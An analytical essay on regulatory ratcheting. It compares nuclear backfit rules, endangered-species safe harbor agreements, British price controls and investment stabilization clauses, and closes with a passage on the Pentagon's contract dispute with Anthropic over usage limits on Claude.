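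In November Japan offered to leave southern Indochina if the oil resumed. Secretary of State Cordell Hull answered with terms that included withdrawal from all of Indochina and from China. To Japanese leaders, this looked like a much larger demand in reply to a concession. American negotiators had already raised withdrawal from China before the freeze, but now it was a condition for getting the oil back, even though a much more recent dispute had triggered the cutoff. Japan's offer is also weak evidence of how the United States would have answered a real concession, because Japanese diplomats kept negotiating after Tokyo had decided on war.

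### How far this applies to firms and regulators

AI companies have protections that Saddam and Qaddafi lacked, most importantly the courts. No higher authority can make two hostile states keep a bargain. If a contract limits a company to one safety test a year, the company can sue when the customer demands three, and the customer knows this before asking. But a judge can enforce only what a statute, rule or contract provides, so a company that agrees to an informal request may have no grounds to sue when a bigger request follows.

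Statutes also make ratcheting harder. A legislature has to raise a requirement in public and usually for every company of the same kind, which makes it difficult to exploit one company's cooperation. An assurance in a statute would outlast the president who signed it, unlike Obama's promise to Iran, although a later Congress could repeal it. An assurance made only by executive order is much closer to the Iranian case, because a later president could revoke it.

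Regulators and companies deal with one another for years, so a regulator has more reason than a state in a single crisis to protect a reputation for restraint. Other companies may cooperate less if they see one company regret complying. But repeated dealings also make further demands possible. Sechser found that demanders who couldn't easily return were more successful, and a regulator can nearly always return. A regulator that sets no limits on its future requests may therefore find it harder to reassure companies than its modest penalties would suggest.

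The stakes are much lower for companies. Qaddafi was killed eight years after his deal, while a developer that trusts the wrong official will usually lose money or time. It can therefore comply even if it half expects a second request. Asking again also takes little effort for the regulator, which can require two more tests by letter without moving military forces. These differences could make growing demands more common in regulation than in the military record, though many of the increases would follow new evidence about risk.

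For these reasons, an AI developer can't use the numbers from interstate disputes to estimate how likely a second demand is. The case histories are more useful, especially where officials have wide discretion and courts have little to enforce, as with national security requests and some export restrictions. Like the Iranian negotiators, a developer in that position could ask exactly which penalties will end if it complies, who else could impose them, and whether they could come back under another name.

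## Rising requirements in regulated industries, and rules that limit them

In several older industries, regulators have accepted written limits on their power to demand more, which companies can enforce in court. Examples include American rules on nuclear plants and endangered species, and British price controls for utilities. All of these limits have exceptions that let the regulator raise a requirement, and how well they protect companies depends largely on how broad those exceptions are.

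### Nuclear power

"Regulatory ratcheting" is an old complaint in the American nuclear industry. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen compared the rules of the 1970s to a ratchet wrench, which tightens a bolt and never loosens it. By Cohen's figures, new requirements between the early and late 1970s increased the steel needed for a plant of a given output by 41 percent and the length of piping by 50 percent. Some changes arrived when a plant was half built, so crews had to tear out finished work while the utility paid interest on a plant that was not yet producing income.

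Researchers still disagree about how much regulation contributed to the growth in costs. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that blames rising regulation, cites work by Eash-Gates and colleagues, who found that indirect costs accounted for 72 percent of the increase for plants built between 1976 and 1988. Indirect costs include the pay of engineers and managers. New rules require new drawings and inspections, which add to that work, but badly run projects also need extra engineers and managers, so the figure doesn't show how much of the increase regulation caused.

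Comparisons between countries help somewhat. A 2016 study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus covered seven countries. According to Reason's *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution*, it concluded that American nuclear costs rose largely because of regulation that followed the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Other researchers dispute the study's data and interpretation. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, which revisits the study, criticizes many progressive supporters of nuclear power for now denying that regulation raised costs much, while opponents of nuclear power insist that it did.

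The American Enterprise Institute's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* reports that South Korea's construction costs fell by about 40 percent between its first reactor and its most recent. In China they fell from about $5,180 per kilowatt at a plant begun in 1987 to about $1,300 for the newest units. Costs therefore don't have to rise. But the researchers behind the Chinese figures credit China's switch from expensive imports to domestic parts, which has little to do with how often regulators changed the rules. ExchangeMonitor's *Growing cost of U.S. nuclear construction is triggered by policy decisions* (2026) reports that Roger Pielke, a senior fellow at the institute, considers regulatory change during construction the largest single driver of American costs.

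Even if Pielke is right, much of this tightening was not ratcheting in the narrow sense. After a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island, the commission would have written new rules whether or not utilities had met the old ones. The standard for radiation doses is closer to ratcheting. American rules require plants to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable," taking cost into account. An operator that finds a cheap way to cut doses may show that lower doses are reasonable, and critics argue that such a standard can use up any saving the industry makes.

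Higher costs could still have been worth paying if they made nuclear plants safer. Most of the dispute has been about money, but *Uranium Triangle* (2022) examines whether the closer scrutiny of the 1970s improved safety. A regulator would want to know this before loosening requirements.

#### The backfit rule

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits its own demands through its backfit rule. The current text, *Backfitting* in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a backfit as a change to a plant's equipment, design or procedures that results from a new requirement after the plant has received a key approval, such as its construction permit or operating license. A new staff interpretation of an old rule also counts, because otherwise an inspector could raise the standard by reinterpreting it.

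To impose an ordinary backfit, the commission must show in a documented analysis that the change would substantially increase overall protection and that the increase justifies the cost. Suppose the staff wants a plant to add a backup pump. The commission can't require it if it would barely improve safety, even if it is cheap, or if it would cost far more than the safety gain could justify. The analysis must include the cost of shutting the plant down or delaying construction, and consider whether the added complexity could create risks. The commission can't require the pump just because the operator can afford it or installed the last one without complaint.

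The cost test does not apply in three situations:

- The plant is out of line with its license, the commission's rules or the operator's own written commitments.
- The change is necessary for adequate protection of the public.
- The commission is defining or redefining what counts as adequate.

The commission must order any change needed for adequate protection, regardless of cost, although cost may be a factor in choosing between two methods that both provide that protection. In an emergency, it can act first and write the justification afterward.

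The exception for written commitments gives operators a reason to be careful about volunteering improvements. Once an operator promises an improvement in writing, the cost test no longer applies to it, because the commission can enforce the promise as a matter of compliance.

A court helped shape the safety exceptions. The commission adopted an earlier version of the rule in 1985, and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued. A federal appeals court struck it down in 1987 because its wording could have let the commission consider costs when deciding what adequate protection required. The commission rewrote the rule in 1988, and the same court upheld it in 1989.

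The commission decides what counts as adequate protection, so it could redefine the term to get around the rest of the rule. In practice, it has used its safety powers to tighten requirements in response to serious new evidence. In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, it relied on adequate protection to order plants to prepare portable equipment for a long loss of power.

Staff have also tried to use the compliance exception where it didn't apply. In 2015 they told the operator Exelon that valves at two Illinois plants violated requirements, although the agency had earlier accepted the plants' analysis. Exelon appealed within the agency and won in 2016. The case is some evidence that the rule restrains the staff, at least when the operator is large enough to contest their findings.

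It is much harder to say whether the rule lowered construction costs, because American utilities started almost no new plants between its adoption and the 2010s. As a result, it mainly protected plants already running. The rule also did nothing for a company still designing a reactor, because the company had no approval to protect.

#### Approved designs and recent changes

A separate set of rules, Part 52, lets a designer settle safety questions before construction starts. Once the commission certifies a standard reactor design, companies can build it at several sites without arguing over the same questions again. To change a certified design, the commission must conduct a new public rulemaking and show that the change meets one of several listed grounds, such as being necessary for adequate protection or providing a substantial safety gain that justifies its cost. When a plant uses a certified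 design, these protections take precedence over the backfit rule.

Reactor designs have changed after certification. The commission certified Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor in 2006. In 2009 it adopted a rule on aircraft crashes, a delayed response to the September 11 attacks, and Westinghouse redesigned the building that shields the reactor. The commission approved the revised design at the end of 2011, after site work had begun in Georgia for the first two AP1000s in the United States.

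In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. The order calls for "stringent thresholds" for when the commission may demand design changes after construction starts, and requires it to reconsider the "as low as is reasonably achievable" standard. As of mid-July 2026, the backfit rule in the Code of Federal Regulations had not been amended since 2024. A higher threshold would give builders more certainty. It would also make it more important for the commission to catch mistakes before construction, and the order gives it at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor's license.

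### Endangered species

Nuclear operators feared that demands would grow after they had built something, and American landowners had reason to fear that good forestry would bring new restrictions. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids harming a protected animal, and for decades regulators counted serious damage to its habitat as harm. But the ban applied only where the animal lived, so an owner could cut suitable trees freely until protected birds moved in, and could then lose the right to cut them.

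#### Cutting the trees before the birds arrive

The red-cockaded woodpecker, a protected bird of the American Southeast, nests mainly in pines more than 70 years old and can travel up to 15 miles to find a home. Guidelines from 1985 required landowners to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony. Protecting 200 acres of mature pine for one colony meant giving up $30,000 to $200,000 in timber at mid-1990s prices.

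Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, tested whether owners cut early to avoid this. They used a government survey of 1,199 privately owned forest plots in North Carolina and counted the known colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each. Owners harvested 385 of the plots between 1984 and 1990. They compared the plots, controlling for the age, species and value of the trees and the productivity of the land.

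| Colonies within 15 miles | Chance of harvest, 30-year-old pines | Chance of harvest, 50-year-old pines | Chance of harvest, 70-year-old pines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 44.1% | 61.5% |
| 7 | 28.0% | 44.3% | 61.7% |
| 171 | 33.8% | 50.9% | 67.8% |

A few woodpecker colonies made almost no difference. Where there were many, owners were six or seven percentage points more likely to cut their trees, and they cut them about three years younger on average. Lueck and Michael think a small number of owners probably made large changes. If one owner in ten had cut at 40 years instead of 70, the average cutting age would have fallen by about the same amount. Ben Cone, a North Carolina landowner who became famous for fighting the government over woodpeckers, went from cutting at 80 years to 40.

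They estimate that early cutting removed between 5,000 and 15,000 acres of woodpecker habitat in the southern coastal plain, at most 1.6 percent of the region's mature pine. But under ideal conditions, that habitat could have housed 25 to 76 colonies, and in the early 1980s the main woodpecker area had only 84 colonies on private land.

The woodpeckers did not settle at random, so the areas around them may have differed in ways the survey missed, such as the number of sawmills nearby. The result for colonies within five miles was also too imprecise to rule out chance. However, Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* also found that owners near woodpecker habitat were more inclined to cut, and to clear the whole stand when they did. The National Association of Home Builders had recommended the practice in a 1996 guide for developers, calling it the "scorched earth" technique.

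This is the ratchet effect, applied to trees instead of output. Knowing the rule in advance didn't help the owners, just as it hadn't helped the students stuffing envelopes, because the restriction still depended on how good a habitat each owner provided.

#### Safe harbor agreements

In 1995 the Fish and Wildlife Service began offering landowners in North Carolina safe harbor agreements under the Endangered Species Act. The owner and the agency count the birds already on the property, and the owner promises to maintain habitat for that number. If better habitat attracts more birds, the owner's obligation stays the same. States Newsroom's *Conservationists worry Endangered Species Act changes could threaten recovery efforts* (2026) describes the version used in Louisiana, where an owner may remove the extra birds' trees after giving officials 60 days to try to move the birds.

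Suppose an owner starts with two bird colonies and lets the pines age until five more arrive. Under the 1985 guidelines, which required 200 acres per colony, the owner's obligation would have grown from 400 acres to 1,400, but under the agreement it stays at 400. The government gives up the power to demand protection for the five new colonies, which might never have arrived without the agreement.

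Early cutting seems to have faded at about this time. *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2004) used a survey of 530 North Carolina landowners covering the mid-1990s and found little evidence that nearby woodpeckers led them to cut timber sooner. The change is consistent with assurances working, but the agency had also roughly halved the required acreage in 1992 and become more flexible in enforcing the rules. The later survey also covered only owners outside the timber industry and recorded less about their trees, so it can't separate the effect of the assurances from that of the lighter requirements.

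According to the Interior Department, 459 landowners had enrolled about 2.5 million acres in statewide agreements for the red-cockaded woodpecker by 2024, and the number of groups of birds on private land had increased. *Feds move red-cockaded woodpecker closer to recovery* (Doyle, 2024) reports that the total number of groups rose from about 1,500 in the 1970s to about 7,800. Most colonies in the mid-1990s were on public land, so the agreements can explain only part of the recovery.

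#### "No Surprises"

Safe harbor agreements suit owners who improve habitat. Developers and timber companies that expect to damage it need a permit, which they have been able to get since 1982 by submitting a conservation plan. The government issued only 14 of these permits in the first decade, according to the federal court decision *Spirit of the Sage Council v. Kempthorne* (Sullivan 2007).

In 1994 the US government promised that a company with an approved habitat conservation plan would face no further demands for land or money, even if the plan later proved inadequate. The Federal Register's *Habitat Conservation Plan Assurances (“No Surprises”) Rule* (1998) made this promise a binding regulation. The protection covers only the species in the permit and lasts only while the company carries out its plan properly.

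Suppose a timber company sets aside 1,000 acres for an owl, and ten years later beetles kill half the trees there. If the plan included measures for beetles, the company must carry them out. If beetles were foreseeable but the plan didn't cover them, the agency can't require anything more without the company's consent. If nobody could have foreseen them, the agency may ask the company to manage the 1,000 acres differently, but it can't ask for more land. The agency must prove, with the best available data, that the event was unforeseeable, which gives it a strong reason to consider risks like beetles before it signs.

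When biologists know too little about a species to write a reliable plan, the agencies said they would either refuse the permit or include a procedure for adjusting the plan as they learned more. If the permit includes such a procedure, the company agrees to it before knowing what the adjustments will be. The government can still add protection at its own expense.

Between 1994 and 2002 the government issued 379 permits with these assurances, covering about 30 million acres and more than 200 species. The assurances probably explain some of the growth in permits. But in 1995 the Supreme Court confirmed that the ban on harm could include habitat damage, which gave landowners another reason to want one.

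Environmental and Native American groups challenged the promise in court. In 2003 Judge Emmet Sullivan found that the government had adopted a companion rule, on when it could revoke permits, without giving the public a proper chance to comment. In 2004 he barred new permits with assurances until the agencies had corrected this. The Fish and Wildlife Service then stopped approving these permits altogether for a time, according to the California Planning & Development Report. The government readopted the companion rule, and Sullivan upheld both rules in 2007. The companion rule lets the government revoke a permit if continuing the activity would threaten a species' survival and the government hasn't fixed the problem itself.

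#### When the requirement disappears

The assurances protect companies against stricter demands, but in 2026 the government loosened the rules. In July it removed the definition of harm that had covered habitat damage, effective September 14. The agencies explained in the Federal Register's *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026) that they now considered the old definition unlawful. They will not reopen permits issued under it, because doing so would upset "settled expectations."

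Existing agreements remain valid but may be worth much less. Karrigan Börk, a law professor at the University of California, told States Newsroom that landowners who can cut habitat freely have no need of a safe harbor. Companies that restored habitat to sell credits to developers could lose more. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *Summary of the Final Rule Rescinding the Definition of ‘Harm’* (2026) cites an informal industry survey in which firms said the proposal had put $300 million of investment at risk. The agencies gave the firms' objections little or no weight, reasoning that the market existed only because of an unauthorized rule. The survey figure is rough, and the center had itself argued for the restoration firms, but their complaint is reasonable because a promise not to raise requirements does not protect a company that invested expecting the existing ones to last.

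The new policy may not last either. Environmental groups and two tribes sued as soon as the agencies published it, according to NPR's *Environmental groups sue government to stop a big change to the Endangered Species Act* (2026). If the old definition returns, a landowner who has cut down old pines in the meantime would need decades to restore them.

### Price controls for utilities

When Britain privatized its telephone, gas, water and electricity companies in the 1980s and early 1990s, it needed to limit the prices of monopolies without removing their reason to cut costs. The economist Stephen Littlechild proposed letting prices rise each year by inflation minus a fixed number, X. If inflation is 3 percent and X is 2, prices may rise by 1 percent. The regulator sets X for a fixed period, usually about five years, and the company keeps any savings beyond what X requires. At the end of the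 period, the regulator reviews the company's costs and sets new prices.

Each scheduled reset brings back the ratchet effect. Suppose a company could save £10 million a year, and the regulator passes all such savings to customers at the next reset. The company keeps much less if it makes the saving late in the period than if it makes it early.

| Year in which the company makes the saving | Total it keeps if prices reset after year 5 | Total it keeps if every saving lasts five years |
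|---|---|---|
| 1 | £50 million | £50 million |
| 3 | £30 million | £50 million |
| 5 | £10 million | £50 million |

A company that thinks of the saving in year 5 gains more by waiting a year to make it. It may even want to spend more in year 5, because if the regulator bases the next five years' prices on that year's costs, an unnecessary £10 million could bring in £50 million later. Some regulators have removed the reason to wait by letting a company keep each saving for the same number of years, regardless of when it makes the saving, as the last column shows. They must still check for padded costs.

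Companies do seem to time their spending around regulatory reviews. Di Tella and Dyck (2008), in *Cost Reductions, Cost Padding, and Stock Market Prices*, studied electricity distributors in Chile and found that price caps led them to cut costs, but costs tended to rise in the years regulators used to set new prices. In Germany, Cullmann and Nieswand (2016), in *Regulation and Investment Incentives in Electricity Distribution*, found that distributors invested more in the year that determined their future revenue. Some of that investment may have been useful work that companies rescheduled, so the German result is better evidence of strategic timing than of waste.

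British regulators have also reopened a price control early. In August 1994 Littlechild, by then the electricity regulator, announced price cuts of 11 to 17 percent for the regional distributors, to start the following April. That winter one of them, Northern Electric, fought off a takeover by promising its shareholders more than £500 million, which showed how much it could afford. In March 1995, before the new prices took effect, Littlechild announced a review, and in July he set a further cut of 10 to 13 percent for 1996.

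This comes close to ratcheting in the narrow sense. The regulator increased its demand without notice because it had learned that companies could bear more. However, it learned this from a takeover defense, not from the companies' compliance with an earlier price cut. The companies could have taken the dispute to the competition authority, but they accepted the new terms. Two years later, a new government imposed a one-time tax of about £5 billion on privatized companies, which no promise by a regulator could have prevented.

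Schools offer a cleaner test, because researchers can compare schools that faced the same rule with different stakes. North Carolina paid teachers bonuses when their school's test scores grew by more than a target. The target depended on the same pupils' earlier scores, so high scores one year raised the target for the next. When fifth graders did well, a school that ran through eighth grade had to meet the higher target itself, while a school that ended at fifth grade left it to the middle school.

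Macartney (2016), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, used this difference and found that schools held back less when they had fewer years left with their pupils. Teachers' effort appeared to be the main reason. The finding suggests that basing one party's requirements on another party's results could reduce the ratchet effect without freezing the standard. This is unfair, however, because the middle school inherits a target it did nothing to earn.

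### Investment contracts

A foreign company planning to build a mine can abandon the project if the tax is too high. Once it has spent a billion dollars on the mine, it will stay as long as it can cover its running costs, so the government can raise the tax. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. Some concessions similarly leave a state less able to refuse the next demand, but here the company weakens its own position by investing.

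Companies respond by asking for stabilization clauses. Under a freezing clause, later changes in the law don't apply to the project. An economic equilibrium clause lets the law change but requires the government to make up the investor's loss, perhaps by lowering another tax. Disputes usually go to international arbitrators, since an investor may not trust the courts of the government it is suing.

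A government can still break these clauses. Libya nationalized the oil concessions of Texaco and a partner in 1973 and 1974, despite a clause that barred changes without the companies' consent. The clause helped the companies win an arbitration ruling in 1977, and Libya settled by delivering crude oil worth $152 million.

### What made the promises hold

| Promise | Legal form | Who can enforce it | Who pays if the government needs more |
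|---|---|---|---|
| Backfit rule | Agency regulation | Officials on appeal, then courts | The operator, if the change passes the cost test or fits an exception |
| "No Surprises" | Regulation and individual permit | Courts | The government, for any extra land or money |
| British price control | Company's license | Competition authority on appeal, and courts | Customers or shareholders, depending on the new terms |
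| Stabilization clause | Contract | Arbitrators | Usually the government |

Legal force mattered in all four cases, but a regulation offers less protection than it seems to, because the agency that wrote it can rewrite it. Public procedure slows the rewriting, but it also delays the promise itself, as the 2004 suspension of the "No Surprises" assurances showed. Individual permits and contracts proved harder to undo. When the government dropped the old definition of "harm" in 2026, it left existing permits unchanged.

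A right to challenge a regulator helps a company only if the company is willing to use it. Exelon appealed a demand about its valves and won. Britain's electricity distributors accepted a second price cut without appealing. They had just shown how profitable they were, and a formal appeal could have left them with a worse result.

Compensation handles new information best, because it separates whether to act from who pays. Under "No Surprises," officials who discover that an owl needs more forest can buy it without breaking their word. The backfit rule offers no such payment, so it needs broad safety exceptions, and operators have to trust the commission not to abuse them. But compensation only works if the government has the money to pay. Commenters on the 1998 rule pointed out that Congress had set aside no money for surprises. The agencies replied that they depended on Congress for money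 to enforce the act anyway. That is true, but without that money they still can't buy the forest the owl needs.

### When a promise protects a bad standard

Critics of all these arrangements argue that they lock in whatever the regulator believed when it made the promise. Commenters on the "No Surprises" rule noted that some permits cover huge areas for many years, which makes surprises likely, and that droughts, fires and diseases are not rare. The agencies answered that companies had to plan for foreseeable disasters. But under the rule, a company owes nothing extra if both sides overlook a foreseeable disaster.

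In nuclear power, the critics' best example is the commission's 3-to-2 vote in January 2019 to weaken a rule it had drafted after Fukushima. The draft would have required plants to prepare their emergency equipment for floods and earthquakes larger than those they were designed for, using new estimates of the danger. The majority said that imposing this on every plant wasn't justified under the backfit rule, and left the matter to individual reviews. The dissenters thought the commission was ignoring the main lesson of the disaster. The backfit rule put the burden of proof on those who wanted the change, but a majority could still have required it by declaring it necessary for adequate protection.

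Price controls can lock in a regulator's mistake in the company's favor. In 2013 Britain's energy regulator began setting controls for eight years instead of five, hoping that companies would plan further ahead. The longer period gave companies more reason to cut costs, but it also made customers pay for longer when a forecast was too generous. The consumer group Citizens Advice estimated in 2017 that overly generous assumptions would give network companies £7.5 billion in unjustified profit over the period. The regulator went back to five years for the next round.

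Stabilization clauses can also deter governments from passing laws that have nothing to do with taking an investor's profits. In 2003 Amnesty International argued that the agreements for an oil pipeline from Azerbaijan through Georgia to Turkey would discourage Turkey from improving its protection of human rights, because the government might have to compensate the pipeline's owners. The company leading the project responded that year with a binding commitment not to use the agreements against such improvements. The agreements still protected its lenders and shareholders from a sudden tax or seizure, which was the protection they had needed in order to invest.

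## The Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million for AI services while two limits on military use of the company's models were in force. Eight months later, after Anthropic refused to lift those limits, the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security. Two lawsuits have since made many of the emails, memos and deadlines public. Judging by that record, the Pentagon seems to have made all its demands at once and then raised the penalty for refusing, rather than asking for more each time Anthropic gave way.

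### A contract with two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in 2024. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, started using a dedicated version, Claude Gov, in March 2025. Lin adds that the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and that its AI office signed the two-year, $200 million agreement in July.

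Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. By January 2026, its usage policy for defense work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) adds weapons development to the list. The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks and attacks a target without a human decision.

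These limits were only contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic also trains its models to decline some requests, so Claude can refuse to do something the contract allows. These refusals are easy to confuse with the contract limits, and the Pentagon came to object to both.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In fall 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

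From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

One of Anthropic's offers backfired. According to a declaration Michael later gave the court, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Lin describes this as an offer to permit exceptions, but Michael's risk assessment in March described it as a demand for an "approval role" in military decisions. The offer seems to have made Anthropic look more controlling than a flat ban would have, which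 is the risk Pauly sees in concessions. The Pentagon also had a practical objection. Mint's *Pentagon taps Boeing, Lockheed Martin in first step to blacklist Anthropic*, relaying reporting by Axios, says officials thought seeking approval for individual uses was unworkable.

On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services. The same month, American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. According to RedState, press reports that Anthropic placed in the court record identify this operation as the cause of the next quarrel. An Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's part in it, and Michael treated the question as a sign that the company might interfere in future missions. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.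 Lin notes that Michael didn't identify anything the company had done to stop it.

### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said many other vendors had never raised them. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits.

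These threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the other that the Pentagon can't afford to lose it. The Pentagon did depend on Claude, which Mint reports was the only AI model operating inside classified military systems at the time. Mint also reports that an official said removing it would be painful but that the Pentagon would make Anthropic "pay a price." The day after the meeting, the department asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin how much they relied on Claude.

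Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies like the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

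Michael finished a four-page risk assessment afterward, on March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they didn't reach a deal. On March 5 the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a press report from that week that the military was using Claude in the war against Iran.

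| Date | What the Pentagon asked for | Penalty for refusing | Limits in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude, under the existing usage policy | None | None |
| Fall 2025 | All lawful uses | None on record | All restrictions at first, then the two bans |
| February 24, 2026 | All lawful uses | Threat of designation and exclusion, or of compulsion | The two bans |
| February 27, 2026 | All lawful uses | Government-wide ban, designation, and a bar on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | The two bans |

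### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws that let the government exclude a supplier that poses a "supply chain risk." Congress requires challenges under one of them to be filed directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts on March 9.

| | San Francisco district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
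| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the supplier might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion lawful, 2–1 |
| Main reason the Pentagon acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

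Lin held that section 3252 is about covert attacks, and that a company openly insisting on its contract terms isn't committing one. The government had also abandoned its most alarming claim, made in Michael's assessment, that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic can't reach a model once it is running on military systems, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. By the summer, government lawyers argued only that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it.

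The district court also found that Hegseth had skipped steps meant to prevent misuse of the law. Pentagon rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael assessed it instead, while negotiating the contract. An official who does both can turn a bargaining disagreement into a security finding. Michael's memo comes close to describing this when it says that Anthropic's risk level rose "over the course" of the negotiations from a manageable business matter to an unacceptable threat.

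Lin ruled that the designation, the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors were all unlawful. The government conceded that no statute authorized the order to contractors. The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, a right Anthropic had never contested.

Section 4713 is broader, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under it in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's operation by training it to decline certain tasks. The law didn't require a bad motive, and Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions." The majority also accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude altogether instead of reviewing its uses system by system.

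Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the National Law Review, she thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, like the sabotage listed beside it. Otherwise, the government could exclude any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked. The Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers for not paying their bills, which could count as a supply chain risk under the majority's reading. That reading is possible, but it lets the government use a law about security threats in many ordinary contract disputes.

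#### Whether speech or refusal caused the ban

Both readings of the statutes can stand because the statutes are worded differently. The courts' findings about free speech are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The same usage limits had been in force for two years without anyone calling the company a risk, and Michael's memo complained repeatedly about its statements to the press. The D.C. Circuit majority found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and the exclusion. In the passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation* (2026), the majority points out that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract despite its years of campaigning for AI safety. Officials also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on military AI.

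The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because Amodei's statement of February 26 was both the final refusal and the sharpest public criticism, and what followed could be a response to either. The majority has the stronger evidence that advocacy alone hadn't provoked the Pentagon before, while Lin has the stronger evidence that a contract dispute alone didn't require a government-wide ban. The Pentagon might otherwise have handled the refusal quietly, but the penalty may have been much harsher because the refusal was public.

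#### Since the rulings

In early September, after Lin's ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. Later that month, the D.C. Circuit upheld the separate exclusion under section 4713.

On October 13, Anthropic asked all of the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicated a narrower kind of threat. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reported that a think tank aligned with the president urged the court not to rehear the case.

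Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the D.C. Circuit has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the judges are willing to step in, but they don't show how often the judges decline to do so. If the full court sided with Henderson, the Pentagon would lose the legal basis for the exclusion, though it could still choose other suppliers.

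### Did the demands grow?

The first of the three questions, whether the demand grew, depends on the starting date. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic dropped most of them and the Pentagon kept asking for the rest, so the demand hadn't grown since then. Anthropic's concessions came after the demand for all lawful uses, so they can't explain why the Pentagon made it.

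If the account starts in July, the Pentagon's demands appear to grow. The Pentagon signed the $200 million agreement while the limits were in force and within months wanted them removed. Lin's account doesn't suggest that the Pentagon had warned Anthropic of this, so the growth also seems to have been unannounced. Hegseth's January memo did announce a general rule, but Anthropic had already been facing the demand for months.

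Even on this view, the Pentagon has a partial defense. It raised the demand while discussing a new platform, and a customer can ordinarily ask for new terms when it buys something new. But the February ultimatum also put all of Anthropic's existing military business at risk.

The case for ratcheting is weakest on the third question, whether the demands would have grown without the earlier compliance. The January memo required the same clause from every AI supplier, including any that had conceded nothing to the Pentagon. The Pentagon would almost certainly have demanded it from Anthropic even if the company had kept all its restrictions in the fall. The memo came after the talks with Anthropic began, so the dispute may have helped prompt it. But in that case Anthropic's resistance would have led to a rule for everyone, which is close to the opposite of ratcheting.

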